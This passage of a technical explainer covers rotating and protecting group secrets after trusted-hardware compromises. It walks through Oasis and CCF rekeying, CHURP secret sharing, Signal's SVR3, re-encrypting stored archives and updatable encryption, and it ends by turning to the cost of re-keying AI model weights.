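KMAC is a hash function that also takes a key. Only the latest checksum needs to be on the blockchain. A new member asks another enclave for secret₅ and checksum₄ and computes their KMAC hash. If the hash matches the published checksum₅, secret₅ and checksum₄ are genuine. The new member can then use checksum₄ to verify secret₄ in the same way, and so on back to generation 0.

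### A thief on the committee

The chain links the checksums, but each secret is random. A thief who has secret₄ can use checksum₅ to test guesses at secret₅, but there are far too many possible values for this to work.

A machine that leaves the committee after generation 4 can't compute later generations of the secret, so the "forward-secret" design actually provides post-compromise security. Oasis designed its separate short-lived secrets for cases that need forward secrecy.

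Upgrading a compromised member protects later generations of the secret only if the upgrade fixes the vulnerability. If the flaw is in the processor and the vendor has no fix, a new version of the program will still receive generation 5 on the same vulnerable machine.

The network has to remove a compromised machine through its rules on committee membership or blacklist its processor. Leaving the machine out when encrypting the new secret is not enough, because it could ask another enclave for a copy in step 5. According to the code documentation on pkg.go.dev, the policy that governs copying lists approved programs, and a program may always copy from other instances of itself. A compromised machine running the same program as the others would therefore be allowed to copy the secret.

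An attacker who controls a member's signing keys could also interfere with the rotation. They could propose a secret they already know, and the other members couldn't tell that it wasn't random. Or they could use up the one proposal allowed each epoch by sending encrypted copies that nobody can decrypt, which would keep the old secret in use. Both are further reasons to evict the compromised member before rotating the secret.

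### Copying many generations

Every new member copies all the old secrets, so starting one takes longer after each rotation. Oasis measured the startup time on a single local machine, without network delay. The last column is based on a new generation every day.

| Generations | Time to copy them | When daily rotation would reach this number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 seconds | 10 days |
| 100 | 52 seconds | About 3 months |
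| 1,000 | 2 minutes 45 seconds | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 21 minutes 17 seconds | 27 years |

The times are close to a fixed 40 seconds plus an eighth of a second for each secret. On a real network, a member that waited a tenth of a second for each reply would need about 17 more minutes to copy 10,000 secrets. That is acceptable because each machine does this only once, and a member that stops partway can resume where it left off. The number of generations is therefore a weak reason not to rotate. The bigger drawback is that the committee has to keep protecting every old secret for as long as any data depends on it.

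### Whether Oasis rotates its master secrets

Oasis still lists ADR 0022 as "Proposed", but it has built the feature. Oasis' *Eden Upgrade* describes a release scheduled for 29 November 2023 that added support for rotating the keys to stored data, as often as daily. Oasis said this would "partially mitigate" the effects of compromised nodes after a TCB recovery.

It is less clear whether Oasis's main network rotates its master secrets. A policy setting gives the number of epochs between rotations, and a value of zero turns rotation off. When Oasis explained why Battering RAM and WireTap had not affected the network, it credited its ephemeral keys, governance rules and processor blacklist. It didn't mention rotating master secrets, though rotation would have strengthened its case. In Oasis's development kit, the function that gives an application its long-term keys has no input for a generation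 number, while the function for ephemeral keys takes an epoch.

Neither fact proves that rotation is off. Anyone who depends on Sapphire to protect stored data can check, because a key manager's public status includes its policy and its current generation. If the generation is still 0, the committee has never replaced its first master secret.

### The cost of sending a new secret

Both systems make one encrypted copy of the secret for each member. CCF uses RSA encryption, which produces 256 bytes per copy with a 2,048-bit key. The hospitals' rekey for A and B therefore takes 512 bytes, and a rekey for 10,000 members would take 2.56 MB.

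The total is larger if every member has to download all the copies, as with a shared ledger. The group then transfers 10,000 × 2.56 MB, or 25.6 GB, per rotation. A blockchain may also limit block size. Oasis set its limit at 1 MiB in the Eden upgrade, enough for at most 4,096 copies of 256 bytes. Oasis' *keymanager.rs* shows that it uses elliptic-curve encryption, which produces shorter copies, so a block could hold copies for more members. Oasis does not need that extra room because only the committee receives the master secret.

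Messaging Layer Security, the group-chat protocol, arranges members in a binary tree so that a new secret doesn't have to be encrypted separately for each one. Each branching point has its own key pair, and only the members below it know the private key. To send a new secret, a member encrypts it once for each neighbouring branch on the way up the tree, and everyone in that branch can decrypt the same copy. With 10,000 members, that is about 14 copies, or 3.6 kB.

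A group that changes its secret only a few times a year, after hardware disclosures, would gain almost nothing from the tree. The tree becomes worthwhile when thousands of machines join and leave and the group replaces its secret each time. With 10,000 members and 1,000 membership changes a day, separate copies would add 2.56 GB a day to the ledger, while the tree would add about 3.6 MB.

The saving is smallest just after a large eviction. The removed members knew the private keys of the branches above them, so the group can't encrypt to those branches until the remaining members replace the keys. Until then, the sender has to encrypt to smaller branches, and sometimes to single members. Members also have to process every change in order, which makes the software more complicated. For a group that already has a working rekey like CCF's, that complexity is a greater risk than a few megabytes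 of extra traffic.

### How a rotation can fail

A rotation can appear to succeed, with every member using the new secret, while the thief has it too. The hospitals can look for each of these mistakes:

| Mistake | What the thief gains | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating before removing C | The new secret | See which nodes received an encrypted copy, and whether C is among them |
| Leaving a forged member in the group | Every new secret | Match each recipient to a machine that somebody has seen |
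| Computing the new secret from the old one | The new secret, without needing a member | Review the code that creates it |
| Waiting for members that are offline | More records under the old secret | Look for records that nodes still write under it |
| Forgetting a key | Whatever that key protects | List everything C's enclave held and write down when each item changed |

Deriving new keys can work if the thief doesn't have the secret they are derived from. *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, Zhou and Yin's draft design for Phala, has the key manager compute each period's key from a root key, the application's details and the period's number. Workers never have the root key, so a thief who takes one period's key from a worker can't compute the next. But a thief who takes the root key can compute the keys for every period, past and future. Moving to a new period would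 then change the keys without shutting the thief out, so Phala would have to replace the root key itself.

A member that is offline during a rekey can also expose the new secret. Suppose the hospitals have replaced C with a new machine, D, and B is disconnected when they rekey. A and D can complete the rekey without B, leaving B's encrypted copy of L2 in the ledger. If B has the same flaw as C and nobody has patched it, a thief with B's private key can open that copy before B returns. The hospitals should remove B before the rekey and let it rejoin later, once it has attested again. Secret Network's seed service similarly required each node to attest before it received the new seed.

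Passwords and keys stored in the database itself are the easiest to forget. If the hospitals' records include a password for an outside laboratory's system, a thief with L1 can read it and log in. Rekeying the ledger doesn't change the password, so the hospitals have to ask the laboratory for a new one.

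## Keeping past data safe when a current member is compromised

Rotating the secret protects records written after a thief has left the group. But in CCF and in Oasis's master-secret design, a thief who breaks into a current member can still open all the earlier data. The hospitals have to prevent this before the theft happens, either by erasing old keys or by making sure no single machine holds enough to open everything.

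### Messages and records

Suppose hospital A asks hospital B for a patient's blood type in an encrypted message. B decrypts the message, answers it, and never needs the encrypted copy again, so both hospitals can delete the key. A thief who recorded the message and breaks into B the next day then finds no key to decrypt it.

Erasing keys protects only data that nobody needs to decrypt again. The patient's record is harder to protect, because some machine must be able to get its key for as long as doctors need the record.

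Oasis uses both kinds of key. Users encrypt transactions, which are instructions to a confidential service, with keys that last for one epoch. The service's stored data depends on the master secret.

### How Oasis's ephemeral secrets work

The short-lived keys come from an ephemeral secret that the key manager committee replaces every epoch. Suppose an epoch lasts an hour and the network is in epoch 100. Oasis describes these steps:

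1. As with a master secret, the first committee member to act in epoch 100 has its enclave generate a random secret, here for epoch 101.
2. The member publishes copies encrypted to each enclave on the committee, and the blockchain discards any later proposals for that epoch.
3. Each enclave checks that the secret really is on the blockchain and decrypts its own copy. An enclave without a copy, perhaps because it has just restarted, asks the others until one of them supplies the secret.
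4. The machines that run confidential services ask the committee for the keys they need, giving a key's identifier and its epoch.
5. The enclaves hold the secret only in memory. They never seal it to disk or put it in cold storage, and Oasis says the keys of past epochs are securely erased.

If members keep the secret only in memory and enough of them restart at the wrong time, the whole committee loses the secret and cannot recover until the next epoch. That risk is tolerable when users might have to resend an hour's transactions, but not when the secret is the only key to ten years of medical records.

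Oasis also concedes that the protection does not cover transactions from the current epoch. An attacker who breaks in at 10:55 can read transactions encrypted since 10:00, and may also get the secret for 11:00, because the committee creates it in advance. *Ekiden* (2018), a design for confidential smart contracts, includes such a window in its definition of forward secrecy. A key stolen at time *t* must not decrypt messages from before *t* − Δ, where Δ is a system setting. Shorter epochs make Δ smaller, but they put more secrets on the blockchain and leave less time to deliver each one.

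### The key that opens the old copies

Encrypted copies of an ephemeral secret stay on the public blockchain after the secret is erased. Each enclave decrypts its copies with a private key that Oasis calls the runtime encryption key (REK). An attacker who reads an enclave's REK from memory can download the old copies and decrypt every secret that members encrypted to that key.

Oasis's claim of forward secrecy therefore holds only for epochs before the enclave started using its current REK, so it matters how often the REK changes. In Oasis's code, an enclave generates a random REK when it creates its identity, and keeps the REK in memory. The file that defines the REK has no function for replacing it or saving it to disk, so a REK appears to last until the enclave restarts.

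Suppose an enclave restarts on 1 March and a thief reads its memory on 30 May. With hourly epochs, the thief can recover about 90 × 24 = 2,160 old secrets. If the operator had restarted the enclave every night, the thief could recover only about 24. The thief needs only one enclave, so the committee's exposure depends on the compromised enclave that has been running longest.

Committee members could therefore restart their enclaves regularly, one at a time so that the others can supply the current secret. A better solution would be for each enclave to publish a new REK every epoch and delete the old one after using it. This would add one more public key per member to the blockchain each epoch.

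Even perfect erasure would not hide everything about old transactions, because their results remain in the stored data. Suppose Alice has 500 tokens and sends 120 to Bob. A thief can't decrypt the transaction once its key is erased. But a thief who has copies of the encrypted data from before and after the transfer, and steals the long-term key, can see that Alice's balance fell from 500 to 380 and work out that she spent 120.

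### Splitting a secret into shares

When data must stay readable, a group can divide the long-term secret so that no member holds all of it. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a protocol for doing this while members join and leave. It builds on secret sharing, an older method in which each of *n* members holds one share. Any *t* + 1 shares are enough to recover the secret, but *t* shares reveal nothing about it.

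The shares are points on a polynomial whose value at zero is the secret. With three hospitals and *t* = 1, the polynomial is a straight line. Suppose the secret is 42 and the line is 42 + 7*x*:

| | A (*x* = 1) | B (*x* = 2) | C (*x* = 3) | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original shares | 49 | 56 | 63 | 42 + 7*x* |
| Amount added in the refresh | 5 | 10 | 15 | 5*x* |
| New shares | 54 | 66 | 78 | 42 + 12*x* |

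Two points determine a line, so A and B can recover the secret by computing 2 × 49 − 56 = 42. One point is not enough, because a line through it can have any value at zero. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that a single share reveals nothing about the size of the secret.

To refresh the shares, the hospitals jointly generate a random line that is zero at *x* = 0 and add it to the original line. Every share changes, but the secret is still 42. The hospitals then delete their old shares. A thief who stole 63 from C before the refresh and 54 from A afterwards has points on two different lines, and combining them gives 49.5 instead of 42.

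Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019), an explanation from the project's developers, gives a larger example in which five members hold shares and any three can recover the secret. An attacker who steals two shares one day and two the next has four but still can't recover the secret, because the members refreshed their shares overnight.

The thief must therefore take at least *t* + 1 shares from the same period. If that happens, refreshing the shares again does not change the secret, so the hospitals have to replace the secret.

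### Handing the shares to new members

Suppose a new machine, D, replaces C. C could give D its share, 63, but a thief who stole B's share, 56, last month and now breaks into D would have two shares from the same line. The thief could then compute the secret, 3 × 56 − 2 × 63 = 42.

CHURP avoids this by requiring 2*t* + 1 shares during the handoff, instead of *t* + 1. It uses a polynomial in two variables, of degree *t* in *x* and 2*t* in *y*, with the secret at *x* = *y* = 0. For the hospitals, the polynomial could be F(*x*, *y*) = 42 + 7*x* + 3*y* + *xy* + *y*². A's share is the curve F(1, *y*) = 49 + 4*y* + *y*², which equals A's earlier value of 49 at *y* = 0.

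1. **Share reduction.** A sends D the value F(1, 3) = 70, and B sends F(2, 3) = 80. From these D computes the line F(*x*, 3) = 60 + 10*x*. A and B exchange values to compute their own lines, F(*x*, 1) and F(*x*, 2). Each line gives one point on the curve F(0, *y*) = 42 + 3*y* + *y*², and it takes three points to find the secret.
2. **Refresh.** A, B and D add a random polynomial that is zero at *x* = *y* = 0. The secret stays the same, but the old shares no longer fit the new polynomial.
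3. **Full-share distribution.** The three exchange points again and return to shares of which any two are enough. If the random polynomial equals 5*x* at *y* = 0, D's new value is 78, as in the table.

An attacker who controls one machine in the old group and one in the new group has at most two reduced shares during the handoff, but needs three to recover the secret.

The protocol requires attackers to control fewer than half of each group's members. More than 2*t* old members must also take part in a handoff, where *t* is the largest number of shares a thief can hold without being able to recover the secret. If a group has ten members and up to two may disappear between handoffs, 2*t* must be less than 8, so *t* can be at most 3. With *t* at 3, a thief would need four shares to recover the secret, and the group would lose it permanently if seven shares were lost.

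Members check one another's values against cryptographic commitments, so they can detect false values and switch to a slower version of the protocol. According to Hacking Distributed, a handoff among 100 members takes 2 MB of network traffic when everyone follows the rules, compared with 5 GB for the best earlier protocol. In *Long Live The Honey Badger*, however, Yurek, Xiang and colleagues criticise existing protocols of this type for not handling faults gracefully.

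### Why Oasis wants to use CHURP

Oasis' *ADR 0023* (2025) proposes CHURP because breaking a single key manager enclave today would reveal past secrets, and potentially the stored data of the services that use them. Oasis calls its present method straightforward and exceptionally fast, and wants to offer CHURP as a more secure alternative. According to Oasis, CHURP's main drawback is that handoffs need a lot of computation.

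In the proposal, a service can get a key for one purpose without anyone assembling the master secret. The service sends the key's name to the committee. Each member turns the name into a point *H* on an elliptic curve, multiplies the point by its share, and returns the result. With the original shares from the example, A returns 49*H* and B returns 56*H*. The service computes 2 × 49*H* − 56*H* = 42*H* and uses that as the key. At the sizes real systems use, reversing this multiplication is infeasible, so the service can't recover the master secret, 42, from 42*H*.

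Members seal their shares to disk so that the shares survive a restart, and delete the old ones after each handoff. An operator could still keep a copy of the sealed file, but to get the secret they would need files from *t* + 1 members for the same period and a way to open them.

Oasis still lists the design as "Proposed". Its code already includes data types for CHURP, but that does not show that the main network uses CHURP to protect anything.

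### A flaw that every member has

Refreshing shares works well against an attacker who compromises machines one at a time. Eldefrawy, Lepoint and Leroux (2019), in *Communication-Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups with Dishonest Majorities*, note that the secret can survive even if attackers eventually compromise every member, as long as they never exceed the threshold within one refresh period. If every member has the same processor, a hardware flaw can let attackers exceed that threshold in a day.

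Suppose, as before, that each machine has an independent 1% chance of leaking in a given year. If a thief needs two shares and the hospitals refresh them every quarter, the group's yearly risk falls from about 3% to below 0.01%. But if there is also a 1% chance each year that someone exploits a flaw on all three machines at once, the total risk is about 1%, and refreshing more often hardly changes it.

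Secret sharing can still help after such a flaw becomes public, because the attacker also needs access to the machines. C's administrator can attack C but not A or B. A physical attack such as TEE.fail would require someone to visit two hospitals between refreshes. The hospitals would lose most of this benefit if they rented all three servers from one cloud provider, since the same technician might have access to them all. They would also lose it if a thief with a forged attestation could enrol two fake members, so the group still needs identity rules.

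Using different processors reduces the shared risk, but CHURP needs at least three kinds. The group must have at least 2*t* + 1 members, and if no kind of hardware may account for more than *t* of them, two kinds can cover only 2*t*. The kinds must also fail independently, which Intel and AMD servers do not always do. Battering RAM and TEE.fail worked against both, so a group with one Intel machine, one AMD machine and one of a third kind could lose two of its three shares to one attack.

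The messaging app Signal has used three kinds of hardware to protect the keys that users need to recover their accounts. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes SVR3, which divides each secret between Intel SGX on Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP on Google's and Nitro enclaves on Amazon's. An attacker needs all three parts, so flaws in both Intel and AMD hardware would not be enough. By the time of publication, Signal had deployed an initial version to millions of users and was still rolling out the full system. Connell and colleagues estimate that the servers cost $0.0025 per user per year.

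But losing any one part destroys the secret. Signal says it would rather its recovery service discard every secret than leak one. Signal can accept that loss because most users still have the secret on their phones and can make a new backup. The hospitals would need an offline copy of their key to make the same choice, and they would have to protect that copy too.

SVR3's design also assumes that attackers are unlikely to break all three systems within the time it takes to notice a flaw and replace the affected enclaves. If the vendor offers no fix, replacing them may mean moving to different hardware. The longer replacement takes, the more time an attacker has to break into the remaining systems.

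### Work that needs the whole key

Members can do some jobs without ever assembling the key. For example, they can each produce part of a digital signature from their own share and then combine the parts. Phala Network relies on this in its plan to split its root key, and expects no performance problem because the operations are simple.

A machine that searches a 10-terabyte database normally needs the data key in its memory, even if the group divided the secret from which it derived that key. In Oasis's CHURP proposal, too, the service assembles its key inside its own enclave. A thief who can read that enclave gets the key without attacking the committee.

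A thief who controls the enclave's code can also request more keys, because the requests appear to come from a program that the committee's policy allows. *Ekiden* limits the damage by having key managers refuse further requests from a machine once it has made a set number. Suppose each of 10,000 patients has a separate key and the limit is 50 keys a day. A thief would need 200 days to collect them all, which gives the hospitals time to notice the unusual requests. The limit is less useful if the hospitals often run statistics on every patient, since they would have to raise it to 10,000.

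### Choosing what each machine holds

Limiting the keys on each working machine is useful even if the group never adopts secret sharing. Phala already limits its workers this way. Doing the same for CCF's nodes would require changing its design, because any node may have to read any part of the ledger.

The group can also move its root keys to separate machines with different hardware. Oasis does this by keeping them on its older SGX processors, which will get no more fixes once Intel stops servicing them.

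Oxide, which builds computers as whole racks, uses secret sharing to protect against ordinary physical theft. The machines in a rack each hold a share of a single secret, so someone who steals a few servers or drives recovers nothing useful.

| Measure | What a thief can take from one working machine | What defeats it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase keys when a job ends | Keys in use during the break-in | A saved copy of the key | The machine must fetch the key again for the next job |
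| Give each machine only the keys it needs | Data for that machine's own work | A job that needs every key | A key manager that decides who gets what |
| Keep root keys on different hardware | Keys the root machine has sent it | A flaw in the root machine's hardware | A second type of machine to maintain |
| Share the root secret with CHURP | Keys the committee has sent it | Theft of *t* + 1 shares in one period | Slower key requests and demanding handoffs |

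The hospitals could combine these measures. Suppose they have five years of records, with a different key for each quarter. Each machine keeps the current quarter's key, and the hospitals derive the other 19 from a shared secret, as Oasis proposes. When a doctor at A opens a record from 2023, A gets that quarter's key with B's help, decrypts the record and erases the key. A thief who can only read A's memory for one night gets the keys for the current quarter and any older quarter whose records doctors opened that night.

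If doctors open a few records from every quarter each day, the same thief could collect all 20 keys within a day. Giving each patient a separate key would then be safer, because opening one old record wouldn't put thousands of others at risk.

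## Re-encrypting data already in storage

The hospitals may still have years of records encrypted under data keys that C once held in memory. Replacing the group secret does not change those records. Whether re-encrypting them helps depends on what the thief already has.

### What the thief has

| Does the thief have the data key? | Does the thief have a copy of the encrypted data? | Can the thief read the records? | What the hospitals should do |
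|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Re-wrap the data key and delete the old wrapped copy |
| Yes | No | Not yet | Re-encrypt the records and delete the old copies before the thief gets one |
| No | Yes | Only if the key leaks later | Destroy every copy of the old key, after re-encrypting any records they still need |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Tell the patients, because nothing can make these records secret again |

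C's administrator has the encrypted database on C's disk. If the administrator also took the data key, re-encryption can't protect anything C stored.

Re-encryption can protect records that C never stored. Suppose A keeps a 10-terabyte archive of older records in cloud storage, and C had the archive's data key because its doctors sometimes looked up an old record. C's administrator may have that key but only a handful of the files. To read the rest, the administrator would have to get into A's storage or find a lost backup. If A re-encrypts the archive and deletes the old copies before that happens, the administrator can't use the stolen key to read any more of the files.

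Someone who steals a backup disk can't read it without the data key, but can keep it for years and wait for an attack that opens an old sealed file. The hospitals can prevent this by destroying the data key. They also have to destroy the old wrapping key, because the disk probably contains a wrapped copy of the data key.

Many systems make it hard to destroy a key. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, saves every earlier version of a customer's wrapping key until the customer deletes the key, so rotating it doesn't destroy the old versions. In CCF, the ledger contains each old secret encrypted under the next one. Secret Network is a public blockchain, so everyone already has the encrypted data, and re-encrypting its unconverted state would help mainly by letting nodes destroy the older seeds.

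The hospitals should already be treating any data key that was in C's memory during the exposure window as stolen. Copying of the encrypted data is easier to investigate than the theft of a key, since a cloud provider can log downloads and 10 terabytes would be hard to download unnoticed.

### Why re-wrapping is not enough

In storage products, "key rotation" usually means re-wrapping, which encrypts the same data key under a new key. *Key Rotation for Authenticated Encryption* (Everspaugh, Paterson and colleagues) notes that Amazon and Google both do this, and considers it arguable whether this rotates keys at all, since the data key stays the same. AWS warns customers that rotation "will not mitigate the effect of a compromised data key".

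Re-wrapping is popular because it is fast. AWS's *Change the server-side encryption type of Amazon S3 objects* (2026) announced an operation that changes the key of a stored file without moving any data. The operation is too fast to be rewriting a terabyte of data, since it typically takes milliseconds whatever the file's size, according to AWS's *Updating server-side encryption for existing data*.

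This speed does not help after a TEE break, because C had already unwrapped the data key in its enclave. An attacker who read the key there does not need the wrapped copy.

The file system ZFS encrypts data under a data key, called the master key, and wraps that key under another key that the user supplies. The command `zfs change-key` replaces only the user's key and leaves the master key unchanged. According to FreeBSD's *zfs-load-key* manual page, ZFS continues to encrypt even new data under the same master key. ZFS also doesn't overwrite the old wrapped copy of the master key, so someone who examines the disk may be able to recover that copy long afterwards.

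This affects Oxide, which encrypts its drives with ZFS. Oxide's *Has anybody seen my keys?* explains that the machines in a rack create a new shared secret whenever one joins or leaves, and derive a new user key for each drive from it. Oxide expects this to protect new data from a removed machine that saved the old secret. If its version of ZFS works as FreeBSD describes, the new secret protects only datasets created after the change. Someone with the old secret who later steals a drive from the rack could then derive the drive's old user key, find the old wrapped master key on the disk, and read everything in an older dataset, including files written after the removal.

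*A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) describes a storage design that gives each file its own data key, so a leaked data key exposes only that file. A single secret key unwraps all the data keys, and when it is replaced, existing files still depend on the old secret key. The paper presents not having to re-encrypt stored data as an advantage. But its threat model excludes an attacker who reads the key service's memory while the service is running, which many TEE flaws allow.

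Separate keys are more useful if a machine like C never holds the key that unwraps them. Suppose A's archive contains a million 10-megabyte files, and a separate key manager logs every data key it issues. If C received keys for 20,000 files during the exposure window, A has to re-encrypt 200 gigabytes instead of 10 terabytes.

### The procedure

Suppose the hospitals have removed C and patched A and B. They first make sure that all new records use new data keys, since otherwise the amount of old data would continue to grow. They can then re-encrypt the archive:

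1. **Inventory.** List every file under the old data keys, including earlier versions, replicas, snapshots and backups, and note which key opens each one.
2. **New keys.** Generate random data keys on a patched and re-attested machine, and wrap them under the new wrapping key.
3. **Conversion.** Read a batch of files into the TEE, decrypt them with the old keys and encrypt them with the new ones.
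4. **Writing.** Save the new files in a new place, leaving the old files alone for now.
5. **Verification.** Have a second sound machine read the new files back, decrypt them, and compare a hash of the contents with a hash of the originals.
6. **Switching references.** Copy over any changes that doctors have made since the conversion, then point the database's index at the new files.
7. **Deletion.** Make and test a new backup, then delete the old files along with their versions, replicas, snapshots and backups.
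8. **Destroying the old keys.** When nothing the hospitals need still depends on the old keys, destroy them, including wrapped, sealed and offline copies.

The order protects the hospitals against mistakes. If the program has a bug and writes unreadable files, verification should reveal it while the old files and keys still exist. The hospitals need enough spare storage for a second copy of whatever they are converting, but they can reduce that amount by finishing one batch before starting the next.

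### Where the plaintext appears

The records are in plaintext inside the TEE during conversion and verification. They should not be in plaintext anywhere else, so the program must not write temporary files or include records in crash reports.

A normally decrypts only the records its doctors request. During re-encryption, it decrypts the whole archive and holds both the old and new keys. If A still has the flaw, an attacker who has stolen nothing so far could then take everything. The hospitals should therefore re-encrypt only on machines they have already patched and attested again.

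No patch will stop attacks like TEE.fail, so the hospitals would have to re-encrypt the archive in a data centre that their own staff can't enter. If they have no machine in such a place, it may be better to wait. Waiting gives a thief who has the old key more time to find a copy of the archive, but re-encrypting on an exposed machine could let an attacker take both the archive and the new keys.

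A thief with the old data key may also have changed some records. Storage systems normally use authenticated encryption, which detects changes only when the person making them doesn't have the key. If the thief could write to A's storage, the program would decrypt a forged record without an error and encrypt it under the new key. The record would then look as trustworthy as the others. The hospitals should compare the files with hashes or an offline backup from before the exposure window began. Re-encryption prevents later forgeries, because a thief with only the old key can't produce a valid record under the new one.

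### Deleting the old copies

If a thief has the key but not the data, re-encryption protects the data only if the old copies are also deleted, because the stolen key can still decrypt any that survive.

Cloud storage has several places where old copies can survive. AWS's instructions for changing a file's key list three that also matter here:

- A request that doesn't name a version affects only the current version of the file.
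- Changing a file's key does not change its replicas in other places, so the customer has to send separate requests for those.
- The operation fails on files under a retention lock or a legal hold.

Files under retention locks are the hardest to deal with. The locks prevent anyone from deleting records early, so they also preserve copies that the stolen key can open. If an organisation can't lift a lock, it can only restrict access to the files until the lock expires. Disk snapshots are easy to forget. After a key rotation, AWS leaves existing volumes and snapshots under the old version of the key.

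Deleting a file usually marks its space as free without erasing the data. If a ZFS master key has leaked, FreeBSD recommends that operators ideally copy the data elsewhere, securely erase the drives, create a new storage pool and copy the data back. Operators who can't empty their drives can approximate this by copying the data into new datasets and then clearing the free space. ZFS has a command to clear it securely, but some drives don't support it.

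In the cloud, A can't erase the drives, so it has to trust the provider to discard the old files. A also can't prove to B that no copy is left, because copying a file doesn't change the original. The hospitals should record what they deleted and when, and assume that the thief might find any copy they can't locate.

### All at once or gradually

The hospitals could re-encrypt the whole archive immediately or re-encrypt each file the next time someone changes it. *The Design and Implementation of a Rekeying-aware Encrypted Deduplication Storage System* (2016) calls the immediate approach "active revocation" and the gradual one "lazy revocation". Active revocation protects the data sooner but slows the system until the re-encryption finishes.

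Progress' *Key Rotation* describes two ways to move stored data to a new wrapping key in the company's MarkLogic database. After a rotation, the database uses the new key for new data and switches old data to that key when rewriting it. An administrator who doesn't want to wait can force the change by merging or re-indexing the stored data. After a TEE break, the administrator should also check that the rewritten files have new data keys.

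The gradual approach can take years. If doctors changed a random 2% of the archive's files each month, 78% would still be under the old keys after a year and 30% after five years. Real archives would take longer, because doctors rarely change old records. The hospitals would also have to protect the old keys throughout. *Updatable Oblivious Key Management for Storage Systems* (Jarecki, Krawczyk and Resch, 2019) criticizes gradual re-wrapping for the same reason, since the key server must store the old key until the last file has changed.

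Immediate re-encryption is better when the thief has the key but not the data. The hospitals should start with the files that are easiest to steal, so A's cloud archive comes before tapes in a locked room. If the thief already has both the key and the data, speed makes no difference against that thief, and the hospitals can work at a pace that doesn't disturb the doctors. Gradual conversion is also reasonable for a routine key rotation when nobody suspects a theft. A background job with a deadline is still better than re-encrypting each file only when it changes, because the hospitals can destroy the old keys once the job finishes.

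### Re-encrypting without seeing the data

Because A's archive is in the cloud, A would have to download it, re-encrypt it and upload it again. Over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, 10 terabytes takes about 22 hours in each direction. A could instead send the old and new keys to the storage provider, but the provider could then read everything.

Updatable encryption avoids both problems. A sends the provider a short token, and the provider uses it to move the encrypted files to a new key without seeing their contents. Boneh, Eskandarian and colleagues, in *Improving Speed and Security in Updatable Encryption Schemes*, explain a simple version. Suppose *m* is one block of a file, *i* is its position, *k* is the old key and *k*′ is the new one. *F* is a function that turns a key and a position into a number that looks random:

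Old encrypted block: *c* = *m* + *F*(*k*, *i*)

Token: Δ = *k*′ − *k*

New encrypted block: *c*′ = *c* + *F*(Δ, *i*) = *m* + *F*(*k*′, *i*)

The last step works only if adding two keys also adds their outputs, so that *F*(*k*, *i*) + *F*(Δ, *i*) = *F*(*k* + Δ, *i*). AES does not have this property.

In a toy example, *F* multiplies the key by a public number for each position, here 8, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. If the block is 30 and the old key is 5, the encrypted block is 30 + 5 × 8 = 70. To move to key 12, A sends the token 12 − 5 = 7. The provider adds 7 × 8 = 56 to 70 and gets 126, which leaves a remainder of 25. Encrypting 30 directly under key 12 gives the same result, since 30 + 12 × 8 = 126, so the provider has changed the key without learning the block or either key.

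The toy version isn't secure, because anyone who knows one block and its encrypted form can work out the key. Boneh and colleagues use much larger numbers and add a small error to each output of *F*, which makes recovering the key infeasible. The errors accumulate with each rotation, so each block needs padding to absorb them. In the version they tested most, 16 of every 60 bits are padding, which makes files 36% larger.

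They also built a simpler scheme that uses ordinary AES. At each rotation, the provider encrypts the already encrypted file under a new key, adding a layer. The key holder can recover the keys to all the layers with its current key. Reading a file means removing every layer, so it takes longer after each rotation.

They measured both schemes and the earlier ReCrypt scheme by Everspaugh and colleagues on one processor core with 100-kilobyte messages. The last column applies the measured speeds to A's archive.

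| Method | Re-encryption speed | Time for 10 terabytes on one core |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of AES | 3,766 MB/s | 44 minutes |
| Addition formula with small errors | 80 MB/s | 35 hours |
| ReCrypt, based on elliptic curves | 0.14 MB/s | About 2 years |
| Ordinary AES at its fastest, for comparison | 4,450 MB/s | 37 minutes |

Layering is almost as fast as AES because the provider only encrypts each file once more, whereas conventional re-encryption also decrypts it. Reading is faster with the addition formula once a file has about 50 layers, but Boneh and colleagues recommend layering for files that will go through only 10 or 20 rotations. The hospitals fit that description if they re-encrypt only after hardware disclosures.

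### The limits of updatable encryption

The token is short, but the provider still has to process every byte, so an archive ten times the size takes ten times as long unless the provider uses more cores. The provider also has to delete the old files, because the old key still opens any copy from before the update.

A thief who has the old key must never get the token. In the toy example, adding the old key, 5, to the token, 7, gives the new key, 12. With layered encryption, the token contains the key to the new layer, and the thief can already open the layer beneath it. A should therefore send tokens only to storage that the thief doesn't control, and never to C's disks.

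Some updatable schemes are much faster because they leave the data unchanged. In the design by Jarecki and colleagues, each file has a short header *w*, and its data key is a hash of *w*^*k*, where *k* is the key server's secret. To rotate from *k* to *k*′, the storage provider replaces *w* with *w*′ = *w*^(*k*/*k*′). Since *w*′^*k*′ = *w*^*k*, the data key stays the same. One core can update about 14,000 headers a second, regardless of file size. The update protects against someone who stole *k* from the key server and sees only the updated files, but not against a thief who read a data key in C's memory. After a TEE break, it therefore has the same weakness as re-wrapping.

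Layering could also help in an emergency, even if the hospitals encrypted their archive in the ordinary way. Suppose researchers publish an attack and the fix is a month away. A can generate a new random key on an unaffected computer, send it to the storage provider, and ask the provider to encrypt the whole archive again and delete the originals. A thief who has the old data key but no copy of the archive then can't use that key on anything in storage. This step doesn't need a sound TEE because it never exposes the plaintext. Doctors can't open archived records until the hospitals have a patched machine that can safely hold the new key. The hospitals can then re-encrypt the archive properly.

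## What full re-keying would cost for model weights and checkpoints

The hospitals' archive took up 10 terabytes. After a similar disclosure, a company that trains large AI models could have 700 times as much data to re-encrypt, made up of model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and checkpoints (the saved states of a training run).

Such a company can use attestation to decide which servers may decrypt its weights. Under NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*, guidance for running models on confidential GPUs, a key-management service releases the model's key only to a server that passes a fresh attestation. If every server receives the same key, that key is a group secret, and a hardware flaw puts the company in the hospitals' position. Re-encrypting the weights would cost very little, but the idle GPUs, spare disk space and engineers' time would cost much more. Re-keying also can't recover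 weights that a thief has already copied.

### How much data a developer might keep

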